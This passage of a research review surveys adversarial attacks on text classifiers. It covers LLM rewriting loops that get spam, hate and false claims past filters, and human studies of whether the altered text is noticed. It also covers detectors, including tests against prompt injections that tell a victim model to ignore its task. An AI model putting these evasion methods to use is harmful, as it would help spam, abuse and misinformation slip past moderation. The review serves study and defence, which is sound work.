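The last stage picks the category *a* with the largest loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*ₐ), where *x*ₐ is the review rewritten for that category and *y* is its original label. Suppose the classifier gives a positive review a 0.90 probability of being positive when it is about clothing, 0.70 for books and 0.35 for phones. The losses are 0.11, 0.36 and 1.05, so the program keeps the phone version. Searching more categories lowered the classifier's accuracy further.

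In one example, "amazing knife" became "amazing case", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. But the rewrite also changed "only switched because" to "only problem because", which makes the sentence sound like a complaint, so the new label is not clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues assume throughout that rewriting a text does not change its correct label.

CAT-Gen's text had lower perplexity, a sign of greater fluency, than that of earlier attacks under two of three language models. Under the first, its perplexity was 730, against 964 for the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues and 1,854 for TextFooler. Under the third, TextFooler's text was slightly more fluent, at 337 against 359 for CAT-Gen. Wang and colleagues also count it as an advantage that CAT-Gen's reviews share fewer phrases with the originals, which they call diversity, but low overlap could equally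 mean that a review has lost the original's content.

CAT-Gen's examples also transferred better than TextFooler's. A classifier with a different design labelled 51.5% of CAT-Gen's examples correctly, compared with 85.6% of TextFooler's. CAT-Gen may find weaknesses that many classifiers share, or some of its reviews may have changed sentiment, in which case a second classifier would also disagree with the original label. The transfer figures fit either explanation, and the same uncertainty applies to the results of retraining a classifier on CAT-Gen's examples.

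### Language models in a loop

Large language models removed the need to train a generator or choose a harmless attribute, because they can rewrite a text on request. The Dynamic Deceptor, the more elaborate of the two pipelines in *From Insight to Exploit*, splits the work between four roles. One language model plays all of them, with different instructions for each:

1. The reasoning model explains why the victim model might have given the text its label.
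2. The instructing model turns this explanation into directions for rewriting that particular text.
3. The rewriting model writes the new version.
4. The similarity checker scores how close the new version is to the original, from 1 to 10.

The attack succeeds if the victim model's label is wrong and the similarity score reaches a cut-off, which was 7 for GPT-4o and 6 for Llama-3-70B. Otherwise, the reasoning model explains what went wrong, the instructing model revises its directions, and the process repeats. An attack that has not succeeded after eight rounds counts as a failure. Unlike attacks that use reinforcement learning, the pipeline does not train any of the models, so any improvement between rounds comes from the feedback.

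The second pipeline, the Static Deceptor, drops the reasoning and instructing roles. The rewriting model gets the same general instructions every time and is told only whether its last attempt fooled the victim model and was similar enough to the original.

The researchers tested both pipelines on 100 spam texts, 300 items from a second spam collection, 100 hateful or offensive tweets, 100 severely toxic comments and 100 false political statements. They attacked only items that the victim model had classified correctly, and used the same model as attacker and victim. The last column shows how often texts that had fooled GPT-4o also fooled a smaller classifier not used in the attack.

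| Task | GPT-4o, dynamic | GPT-4o, static | Llama-3-70B, dynamic | Llama-3-70B, static | Transfer from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts | 51.5% | 25.3% | 63.5% | 74.0% | 86.3% |
| Second spam collection | 47.4% | 44.1% | 61.3% | 75.4% | 99.3% |
| Hateful tweets | 96.8% | 92.0% | 98.9% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 86.0% | 60.0% | 68.5% |
| False statements | 65.5% | 63.1% | 100% | 100% | 72.0% |

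PromptAttack, a 2023 method, asks a language model for fixed kinds of change such as typos, synonyms or a plain paraphrase. It succeeded on 0% to 1.15% of the same items across both victim models, even though the researchers had turned off its limits on how much the text could change. The large gap suggests that tailoring the rewrite to a particular text and correcting it after each failure matters more than simply using a language model.

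The model that writes the attack can differ from the victim model. When GPT-4o wrote the texts and Llama-3-70B was the victim, the dynamic pipeline succeeded on 47.8% to 93.1% of items, depending on the task. These rates were close to those with GPT-4o as both attacker and victim, except on toxic comments, where success fell from 75% to 53%.

The dynamic pipeline cost an average of $0.070 per text on GPT-4o, and the static one cost $0.015. The dynamic pipeline's success rate was twice as high on spam texts, but the two pipelines' rates were close on the second spam collection, the hateful tweets and the false statements, and equal on toxic comments.

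### Whether the rewritten text keeps its label

Most of these texts got past the detection software that the researchers tried, but they may not all have kept their original label. In *From Insight to Exploit*, manual inspection found that the rewritten hateful and toxic texts were often milder. In one tweet that gave a woman a score out of ten, the rewrite replaced an insulting word for her with "person". The tweet is still demeaning, but it would be defensible to no longer label it hateful or offensive. The success rate on GPT-4o is therefore hardest to trust on the task where it is highest. The perfect transfer on hateful tweets doesn't show that they kept their label, since any classifier should be less likely to flag a milder tweet.

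The false statements have a similar problem. According to one, a congressman was responsible for a federal loan guarantee to Solyndra, a solar company that failed. In the rewrite, he had supported the guarantee, which is a weaker claim. The researchers also found that the rewriting model sometimes invented scenarios and that the similarity checker still gave these versions high scores.

Spam is a more convincing test, because a message can change a good deal and still be spam. The rewriting model turned one text asking people to call about a customer service announcement into a polite notice about a billing update, with the same phone number and the same purpose. But the model often replaced links and phone numbers with placeholders, so a spammer would have to put the real ones back before sending the message.

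Llama-3-70B was the least reliable similarity checker. It never gave a score of 3, 4 or 5, so its ten-point scale worked almost as a yes-or-no answer. Many of the static pipeline's successful spam examples against Llama contained only fragments of the original message, but the checker still rated them highly. This may explain why the static pipeline appeared to beat the dynamic one on both spam collections. The researchers recommend using GPT-4o as the checker instead.

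They decided against a sentence encoder, the usual check in word-swapping attacks. One encoder gave a similarity of 0.82 to two sentences that differed mainly in describing a project as a "complete success" or a "complete failure", but only 0.29 to the customer service message and its rewrite. GPT-4o scored the opposite sentences 1 out of 10.

### Newer systems and tighter limits

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues), found lower success rates. It attacked four fact-checking systems, which look for evidence about a claim and then compare the claim with it. The attacker sees only whether the system labels the claim true or false and may make ten queries. One language model rewrites the claim, and another revises the first model's instructions after each failure. A rewrite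 counts only if it is similar enough to the original, reads coherently and passes a separate check that the core assertion is unchanged. The attack can make false claims look true and true claims look false.

The attack succeeded on 19.95% to 40.34% of claims against the three systems that use large language models. The rewriting model alone accounted for most of this, succeeding on 14.55% to 35.92%. Revising the instructions helped most against the most robust systems, adding about ten percentage points to the success rate on one of them. An older system that finds evidence by matching words failed on 97.02% of claims, probably because the new wording keeps it from finding the right evidence.

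Attacks that change single words or characters, including TextFooler and CLARE, succeeded on at most 3.90% of claims against the newer systems. Bethany and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven because these attacks need confidence scores, which the fact-checking systems don't provide. The researchers had to run the attacks on stand-in models and transfer the results.

Word swaps guided by a search can still fool large language models. *PivotAttack* (2026) reports a word-swapping attack that uses only the model's output labels and makes at most 100 queries. It succeeded on 93.5% of Yahoo! Answers questions against Qwen2.5, which had not been trained on the task, and changed 1.1% of the words. Against BERT on Yelp reviews it succeeded on 9.7%, so a newer model isn't always harder to attack.

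Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, chose their word changes on a stand-in model and sent each finished text to the victim once. The attack succeeded on up to 50.81% of texts, and on more than 40% for several large language models, including some of OpenAI's. However, any change of label counted as a success, and the victim could answer with labels outside the given list, so a change from "joy" to "happy" might count too. Both results still suggest that PromptAttack failed because its instructions were fixed, not because language models have become immune to small edits.

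### People and a language model at the same task

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine rewriting in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*. They attacked a ModernBERT classifier that judges whether a personal story is truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. The correct label depends on whether the events happened, so a change of tone can't alter it.

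The attackers were 330 people and Llama 3.3, the most effective of three open models in a preliminary comparison. Both received the same instructions and had up to ten attempts to make a lie look true or a true story look like a lie, without changing the meaning. They saw the classifier's confidence after each attempt. The researchers used only stories that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence. They excluded people who failed attention checks, attacks in which the model shortened a story too much, and the 70 human rewrites that independent raters found least faithful to the story.

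| Direction | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a true story look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

When making lies look true, the model also reached its largest effect in fewer attempts than people did, an average of 2.4 against 4.2. But it changed the text in the same way whether it was trying to make a lie look true or a true account look false. Its rewrites contained more of the sensory detail that psychologists associate with true accounts, and fewer words about thinking. People changed these features in opposite directions depending on the goal.

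Pfründer and colleagues then asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception. This made 35.4% of lies look true to the classifier, compared with 53.8% on the first attempt when they had told the model to make lies look true. So roughly two thirds of the first-attempt success could come from the model's ordinary writing style and the choice of stories, while the rest came from the instruction to fool the classifier. Neither kind of rewriting made more than 1% of true stories look like lies on the first attempt.

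*From Insight to Exploit* tested spam and hateful text in only one direction, from harmful to harmless, so its high success rates may partly reflect a language model's habit of writing politely. The paper notes that ordinary paraphrasing often neutralises hateful text. However, PromptAttack, which includes plain paraphrasing, hardly ever fooled the same victim models, so style alone probably doesn't explain the high success rates. Having the pipelines rewrite harmless messages to look like spam would show how much they depend on this habit.

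## What human readers make of the examples

Most of the attacks so far use software to check that a changed text keeps its meaning, but only readers can settle whether it does and whether anyone would notice the change. Few researchers have asked more than a handful of readers. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) list the number of judges used to evaluate earlier attacks: two for TextFooler, three each for BAE and BERT-Attack, five for CLARE and six for PWWS. Larger studies have reported much worse results for the attacks.

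### How the wording changes the answer

Morris and colleagues tested TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues on film and customer reviews. For each attack and dataset, they picked 100 altered texts that had fooled the classifier and had paid online workers rate them, collecting ten ratings per text. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

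Morris and colleagues count the meaning as preserved if readers' average rating is at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

Earlier studies had usually asked how similar the two texts were, and word swaps can score well on that question even when they change the meaning. TextFooler changed a review's praise for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Ten of the sentence's 13 words stayed the same, so a reader could fairly call the versions similar, but hardly anyone would say they mean the same thing. Even when the question was about meaning, the workers often disagreed. On a typical text, the most popular of the five answers got only about five of the ten votes.

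The researchers also mixed short movie reviews that a computer had altered with untouched ones and asked workers to tell them apart. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57% of the altered reviews and mistook 18.6% of the untouched ones for altered.

Odd grammar probably helped readers spot the altered text. A grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were mistakes that people hardly ever make, such as "a grates, lanky flick". The checker found "a" before a plural 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered versions.

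### Tightening the filters until readers agree

Morris and colleagues then reset TextFooler's filters to match human judgement. Workers rated pairs of words for whether swapping one for the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. Based on these ratings, the researchers raised the minimum word similarity to 0.9 from 0.5, the value they give for TextFooler. They then generated texts at five cut-offs for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate those too. The ratings reached "agree" at 0.98. The researchers also used a grammar checker to reject any swap that added an error.

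The table compares the original attack with the strict one on BERT classifiers. Workers did not rate the two inference datasets.

| Texts | Meaning, original filters | Meaning, strict filters | Success, original filters | Success, strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Customer reviews (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
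| Inference (SNLI) | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Inference (MNLI) | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Workers also had more trouble spotting the strict examples and were right 58.8% of the time instead of 69.2%. On Yelp, the average rating was still slightly below 4.

Of the three filters, the word cut-off reduced the attack's success the most. Removing it and keeping the other two brought success on long film reviews back up to 87.1%. Removing the sentence cut-off instead raised it only to 45.0%, and removing the grammar checker to 15.0%. So the original attack succeeded mostly by swapping words that readers don't accept as interchangeable.

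Not all of the few surviving examples are good. The paper's featured example changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films", which is a different form of the same word, not a synonym. Chiang and Lee found this side effect when they raised the same cut-off. In a random sample of ten attempts, the original attack succeeded nine times and the strict one once. The strict attack succeeded by changing "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a review that the classifier had labelled correctly with only 61% confidence. BERT looks fairly robust to synonym swaps that readers accept, but these results don't measure its robustness to careful paraphrases, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge.

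### Comparing attacks fairly

TextFooler's published success rate was higher than the genetic attack's, which suggested that its greedy search was better. Morris and colleagues tested this by running both searches against the same classifier of short movie reviews, with the same filters.

| Filters | Search | Success | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | greedy | 91.1% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | genetic | 95.0% | 3,226 |
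| Strict | greedy | 10.6% | 27 |
| Strict | genetic | 12.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search did slightly better both times, so TextFooler's advantage had come from looser filters. Switching the search changed the success rate by less than four percentage points, while switching the filters changed it by more than 80. Even the small difference between searches may mean little, since the same paper reports TextFooler's success rate on short film reviews as 86.6% in one experiment and 91.1% in another.

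The two searches differ far more clearly in how many queries they need. The genetic search needed 42 times as many as the greedy search under TextFooler's filters and 164 times as many under the strict ones. An attacker whose account might be blocked after a few dozen attempts would choose the greedy search. A developer testing their own model can use the genetic search, but gains little from the extra queries.

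A fair comparison of two attacks uses the same victim model, texts and filters for both, and reports query counts alongside success rates. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions. BERT-Attack and BAE, for example, used very different cut-offs for sentence similarity.

### Nine attacks and 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 participants, over 3,000 texts and nine word-level attacks on sentiment classifiers. The texts were reviews of up to 50 words. In the main part, each participant read five altered texts and five unrelated originals. They said whether each text was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

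The table gives the share of texts that participants labelled correctly and the share that they thought a computer had altered. FGA is a faster version of the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, and IGA is another genetic variant. PSO uses a different evolutionary search, and Kuleshov is an early synonym attack named after its first author.

| Attack | Method | Labelled correctly | Suspected |
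|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered originals | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| IGA | evolutionary search | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | greedy search | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | greedy search | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | evolutionary search | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | greedy search | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | masked language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | evolutionary search | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | masked language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
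| CLARE | masked language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All nine attacks | – | 71.9% | 60.3% |

BAE and CLARE matter most for the claim that automatic examples are harder to detect. Readers suspected their examples less often than most of the others, but agreed with the original label only slightly more often than chance. Both results probably occur because masked language models propose words that fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning.

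TextFooler's texts, by contrast, nearly always kept their label, but readers suspected that 61.5% of them had been altered, and wrongly thought the same of 21.4% of the originals. The rates were similar in an earlier study by Morris and colleagues, whose workers caught 57% of TextFooler's reviews and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals.

FGA does well in both columns, perhaps partly because it limits how many words it changes. FGA and IGA stop after changing 20% of the words, while the study included texts from the other attacks with up to 40% changed, and readers grew more suspicious as the number of changes rose. The limit can't fully explain FGA's results, because readers suspected IGA's texts much more often than FGA's.

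Readers who suspected a text picked out 45% of the altered words without help, and participants who knew how many words had changed found 52%. Readers suspected 87% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", compared with 26% of those they rated "very clear".

The paper's results on grammar are harder to believe. Dyrmishi and colleagues report that participants noticed more errors in altered texts they thought a human had written than in those they thought a computer had written. BERT-Attack's texts seemed to have the fewest errors, although participants who saw them beside the originals said that BERT-Attack had added the most. The questionnaire asked whether a text *respects* grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the analysis counted "yes" as an error, that would explain both results, and bad grammar would in fact raise suspicion, from 44.6% to 73.0%.

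### When people swap the words

Adversarial examples could be bad because of the programs that generate them or because the task itself is hard. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested this by asking 43 online workers to change single words in film reviews until a classifier got the sentiment wrong, while preserving the meaning and grammar. The workers saw the classifier's prediction after each attempt. The researchers also ran four attack programs on the same 170 reviews, and other people rated the results.

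In the table, "kept sentiment" is the share of successful examples that raters still judged to have their original sentiment, positive or negative. Naturalness is on a five-point scale. The last column covers only the successful examples that kept their sentiment. SememePSO is the PSO attack from the previous table.

| Attacker | Fooled the classifier | Kept sentiment | Queries per success | Fall in naturalness |
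|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 10.9 | 0.50 |
| Genetic attack | 38.2% | 86% | 3,558 | −0.16 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 293 | 0.20 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 515 | 0.67 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 140,956 | 0.17 |

People's successful examples did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any of the programs, but people did much worse at preserving the sentiment. They produced valid examples for only about 28% of the reviews, against about 92% for TextFooler (the product of the first two columns). The workers may have drifted towards words that changed the review's opinion because those words shifted the classifier's output. Researchers with experience in language processing fooled the classifier even less often than the online workers did.

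The figure of 10.9 queries is impressive, but it excludes the queries used to colour the words in the interface. Each word was coloured by its effect on the classifier's confidence, which takes one query per word. The figure also doesn't reflect the time people spent, which averaged 111 minutes for four reviews.

The restriction to single words seems to have made the task hard. The same workers fooled the classifier 80% of the time when they could write a whole review of their own, and 86% of the time when they could swap words without having to preserve anything.

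Here, 82% of the reviews altered by BAE kept their sentiment, but only 55% of its texts kept their label in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues. Length is a likely reason, since one swapped word matters less in a long review. In one review, different attacks changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies" or "one of the deepest movies", and raters still gave the review the most negative rating.

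Newer word-swapping attacks show a similar pattern. For *LBA*, ten volunteers labelled 50 altered texts from each of five attacks that use only the victim model's predicted label. On short film reviews, the volunteers' labels matched the original labels 62.8% to 70.4% of the time, depending on the attack. On long reviews, the match rate was between 86.9% and 90.6% for four of the attacks and 64.4% for the fifth.

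### Few ratings of machine rewrites

All of these studies concern word swaps. Even in 2025 and 2026, very few people have rated adversarial texts that a language model rewrote, and there seems to be no such study on the scale of the one by Dyrmishi and colleagues. The pipelines in *From Insight to Exploit* relied on a language model's similarity score and the researchers' own inspection.

The attack in *Q-FAKER* (2025) keeps half of the original text and has GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write the rest, using gradients from a stand-in classifier to guide its choice of words. Four people rated 50 pairs of texts from each of two datasets.

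Human readers' labels matched the official ones almost as often for the altered texts as for the originals (82% against 84% in one dataset, and 94% against 97% in the other). Readers rated the altered texts as more natural (4.11 against 3.93, and 3.87 against 3.64, on a five-point scale). The originals were rough, informal writing, which GPT-2 tidied up. Meaning preservation averaged 3.84 and 3.82, a little under the cut-off of 4 that Morris and colleagues use.

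This somewhat supports the claim that machine-written attacks are harder to notice. But there were only four raters, and the paper describes the second dataset as hateful tweets in one place and spam in another. The raters also scored naturalness on a scale, which is an easier test to pass than asking them directly which texts a computer had altered.

Other recent human checks are small or answer a different question:

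- Pfründer and colleagues used raters to filter out unfaithful human rewrites.
- *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) recruited 31 graduate students to test how well edits hidden in scientific papers escape notice, in a study of attacks on AI reviewers.
- *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025) used three students, who rated only the quality of the language.
- *TextCloak* (2026), which alters training data to keep others from using it, averaged the scores of three people with those of three language models, so the result doesn't show what the people thought.

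Researchers increasingly use language models to judge the examples, since human readers are slow and expensive. GPT-4o, the main judge for *LBA*, gave the original label to 66.2% of that attack's short reviews, close to the volunteers' 70.4%, although the two sets of reviews came from runs with different query limits. Even with similar rates, a language model used as a judge may well make the same mistakes as the model under attack, because the examples are made to mislead such models.

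### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Much of this research assumes that an attack succeeds only if readers don't notice it. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls imperceptibility necessary and recommends measuring it automatically because human evaluation costs too much. *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) rejects the assumption for attacks on real systems. Someone posting abuse wants it to get past the filter and be understood, and a strange-looking post can do both.

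Chen and colleagues give the example of an offensive sentence about a toaster. The automatic word-substitution attack PWWS changed "toaster" to "wassailer" and "place" to "topographic", which destroyed the sentence's meaning. A real attacker would put a space in the middle of the swear word and add "peace peace peace" at the end. Chen and colleagues also collected disguised posts from Chinese social media. One is an advert for a pornographic website that ends with some words about swollen gums.

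ROCKET, an attack built from such tricks, combines five kinds of character edit with a distracting word. It needs only the classifier's decision and requires no knowledge of language processing. On hateful tweets it succeeded 72.4% of the time with an average of 18.5 queries, compared with 56.8% and 139 queries for BERT-Attack. DeepWordBug had a higher success rate on the same tweets, 85.4%, and no attack succeeded often on spam.

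In human ratings of toxic text, ROCKET's simple hand-written rules preserved meaning much better than the more automatic methods. Three people scored 100 examples per attack from 0 to 2 for whether the harmful meaning survived. On toxic text, ROCKET scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. DeepWordBug, which also edits characters, scored 1.03 or 1.45 depending on its settings.

Some attacks are not subtle at all. ROCKET's setting for toxic text, for example, adds 180 copies of "peace" to tweets that average 14 words.

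Other evidence suggests that ordinary users behave more like ROCKET than like TextFooler. *From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) argues that synonym attacks are implausible on social media because users would need to know the model or query it freely. They are more likely to type "Hilter" for "Hitler" or put underscores between letters. The alterations in *Perturbations in the Wild*, which people made in ordinary writing, are also character changes.

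The objection holds when a message only has to reach its reader, as with harassment, adverts for banned goods, and pirated files whose buyers know what they are getting. It fails when the reader also has to believe the message. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that phishing emails and fake news are useless to the sender if they look machine-altered. Chen and colleagues concede the point for spam and fake news, and say only that fluency should come second when the attacker has to choose.

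The tests of ROCKET include fake product reviews, to which it adds the word "up" three times at the start and eight times at the end. Raters gave these reviews 1.78 out of 2 because they were asked whether each review was still inauthentic. The altered reviews were, but few shoppers would trust them.

The two sides contradict each other most directly on training. The 2019 survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* accepts visible errors only in examples meant to make a model more robust, and argues that practical attacks should be unnoticeable. Chen and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that keeping changes small matters for training data but not for attacks. Neither paper supports its view of training with an experiment.

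A training example needs a correct label above all, because a review that has become negative but is still labeled "positive" teaches the model something false. Whether the example must also look natural depends on the text the model will receive. A developer preparing for careless typists or people evading a filter needs examples with visible errors, while one preparing for phishing needs fluent examples.

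## Detecting adversarial text with software

Researchers have also built detectors that score each text and flag it as altered when the score passes a threshold. The catch rate is the share of adversarial texts the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered texts it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both rates. A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because a program that flagged 1% of all texts at random would catch 1% of attacks.

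Spelling correction undoes many typos, so most detectors look for swapped words.

### Swapping rare words for common ones

Synonym attacks tend to replace common words with rare ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in long film reviews altered by the PWWS attack. A typical word that PWWS removed appeared about 1,000 times in the victim model's training data, while a typical replacement appeared about 80 times. Replacing random words with random synonyms produced an even wider gap, so the rarity seems to come from the synonym lists rather than the attack's search.

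Their detector tries to reverse the swaps:

1. Find the words in a text *X* that are rarer in the training data than a set cut-off.
2. For each one, look up its WordNet synonyms and its nearest neighbours in the GloVe embedding. Put in the most common of these if it is more common than the word already there.
3. Run the victim model on the original text *X* and the new text *X′*, and raise an alarm if *F*ᵧ(*X*) − *F*ᵧ(*X′*) > γ.

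Here *y* is the (possibly wrong) label the model gave to *X*, *F*ᵧ is the model's confidence in that label, and γ is the threshold.

In one example, PWWS replaced "smart" with "impertinent" and "sweet" with "odoriferous" in "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy". The classifier's label changed from positive, at 99.9% confidence, to negative, at 56.3%. The detector put "smart" and "sweet" back, and the label returned to positive at 99.9%. The classifier's confidence in "negative" fell by about 56 points, more than enough to flag the text. An unaltered text usually keeps its label when a more common synonym replaces a rare word.

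The researchers set γ so that the detector would flag at most 10% of unaltered validation texts. On long reviews, it caught 76.4% of PWWS's texts and 81.5% of the genetic attack's. On short reviews, it caught 65.6% and 57.0%, respectively. The paper's headline result is an F1 score of 91.4%, which combines the catch rate with the share of flagged texts that had been altered. That score comes from a simpler attack, which the researchers had also used to tune the frequency cut-off.

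An attacker could evade the detector by using only replacement words as common as the originals. In preliminary tests by Mozes and colleagues, this restriction left few words to choose from and made the attacks much weaker.

### Hiding each word and filling it in again

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, dropped the frequency list. Their program hides each word of a text in turn and has RoBERTa suggest three words for the gap. The victim model then labels every refilled text. For a text *x* of *n* words, the score is

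*S*(*x*) = (number of refilled texts with the same label as *x*) / 3*n*.

An unaltered text scores close to 1 because changing one word seldom changes the label. An adversarial text usually lies just past the point where the label changes and depends on a few chosen words, so refilling any of them may restore the old label. For example, the invented attack on a negative review, "the plot is drab and unhurried", made a classifier answer "positive". Refilling each of its six words with three fillers gives 18 texts. If all three fillers for "unhurried" and two of the three for "drab" bring back "negative", the score is 13/18, or 0.72, and a threshold of 0.9 would catch the attack.

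The method's best accuracy was 98.4% on news, 96.7% on long film reviews and 90.1% on short ones. On news articles that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, its accuracy was 98.3%, against 87.8% for the frequency method. It also detected DeepWordBug's typos with 93.8% accuracy on the same classifier, whereas the researchers could not apply the frequency method to typos. The method needs three queries per word, or about 645 for an average long review.

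These accuracy figures come from sets that were half altered and half unaltered, and the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. A real service receives mostly unaltered text and rarely has a labelled sample of the attacks it will face. The tests also left out attacks that rewrite whole sentences, on the assumption that people can usually notice them. That assumption was reasonable for early generators, but it is much weaker now that large language models do the rewriting.

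*RTD-Guard* reduces the number of queries to two. It uses a model originally trained to detect which words in a sentence another model had replaced. The program hides the words this model scores as most likely to be replacements, and flags the text if the victim model's confidence then shifts sharply. Ranking words by importance, as attackers do, works less well for a defender, because the attacker ranks them against the correct label and the defender has only the wrong one.

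All three detectors assume that an attack leaves a few out-of-place words and that removing them undoes the damage. A text rewritten entirely by a language model may have no such words.

### Perplexity

Perplexity requires no access to the victim model. A separate language model reads the text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th of *N* tokens, then

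perplexity = (1/*p*₁ × 1/*p*₂ × … × 1/*p*_N)^(1/*N*).

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.25. The product of their inverses is 5 × 2 × 10 × 4 = 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of that product, about 4.5. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4.5 equally likely tokens. If an attacker replaces the third token with an odd synonym whose probability is 0.001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the product becomes 5 × 2 × 1,000 × 4 = 40,000 and the perplexity rises to 14.1. In real text the rise is often larger, because an odd word also makes the words after it harder to predict.

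A full rewrite may contain no improbable tokens. If the four tokens of a new version have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.2, its perplexity is 4.1, lower than that of the original. A language model writes by choosing probable words, so its rewrites tend to have low perplexity and pass a filter that looks for high perplexity.

Odd words are also harder to detect in a longer text. The swap that tripled the perplexity of four tokens would raise that of a 200-token text by only about 2%. Some filters therefore measure perplexity separately in short stretches called windows.

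### The same false-alarm rate for every detector

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared several detectors at a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table gives the share of altered news articles that each detector caught in attacks on a BERT classifier. "Strict TextFooler" is the version that Morris and colleagues tightened until readers mostly accepted its changes.

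| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | Strict TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 75.7% | 70.8% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
| Word frequency | 82.4% | 91.0% | 64.3% | 63.8% |
| Density estimation | 95.8% | 88.7% | 96.6% | 98.2% |

Detection based on perplexity caught less than half as many of the subtler attacks as of the others. Yoo and colleagues judged perplexity better than guessing but not good enough to use as a detector. Detection based on word frequency was also less effective against the subtler attacks.

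These results give some support to the claim that automatic examples are harder to detect, but the advantage comes from fluent wording, regardless of how the attacker produces it. BAE takes its words from a language model, while strict TextFooler takes them from an embedding and filters them strictly, and the two evaded perplexity checks about equally well. Both have a drawback for the attacker, since strict TextFooler seldom succeeds and readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues often disagreed with the original labels of short reviews altered by BAE.

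Density estimation, the researchers' own method, examines the numbers that the classifier computes just before its final decision, not the wording of the text. It works out which regions those numbers normally occupy for each class of training text, and flags a text whose numbers fall in an unusual region. The method worked well against the subtle attacks on news but caught only 48% to 66% of attacks on short film reviews. It also needs access to the classifier's internals, which a company that rents its classifier from someone else doesn't have.

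An attacker who knows about the detector can evade it more often by continuing to edit after the label changes, which moves the text deeper into the wrong class. This lowered density estimation's performance, but it took more edits and made the texts easier for the perplexity and frequency detectors to catch. An attacker with full access to the model could evade density estimation altogether, but the resulting texts had more grammatical errors and were less faithful to the originals.

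### Filters against whole-text rewrites

*From Insight to Exploit* has the most direct test of filters on rewrites. The researchers ran three filters on the successful texts from their two rewriting pipelines and on plain prompt injections, which told the victim model to ignore its task and supplied a fake answer. Two of the filters measured perplexity, using Llama-2-13B to score the texts. The researchers set the threshold for each collection so that at most 1% of its unaltered texts would be flagged. Windowed scoring used windows of five tokens. The third filter was a language model that answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether a text contained an attack.

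The table gives the share of attacks that each filter missed, as a range over the five tasks and two victim models. It leaves out injections against GPT-4o on three tasks, where fewer than 1% had succeeded.

| Filter | Dynamic rewrites missed | Static rewrites missed | Plain injections missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 91–100% | 77–100% | 67–100% | at most 1% |
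| Perplexity in windows | 98–100% | 98–100% | 7–100% | at most 1% |
| Language model as judge | 95–100% | 92–100% | 0% | 6–31% on dynamic rewrites, 0–32% on static, 0% on injections |

Against the rewrites, the perplexity filters did about as well as random alarms at a 1% rate, which would miss 99% of attacks. They also missed most of the injections, which are obvious to a reader. On false political statements, both perplexity filters missed every injection, while the language-model judge caught them all. An injection in ordinary English can have ordinary perplexity, so getting past a perplexity filter is weak evidence that an attack is hard to notice.

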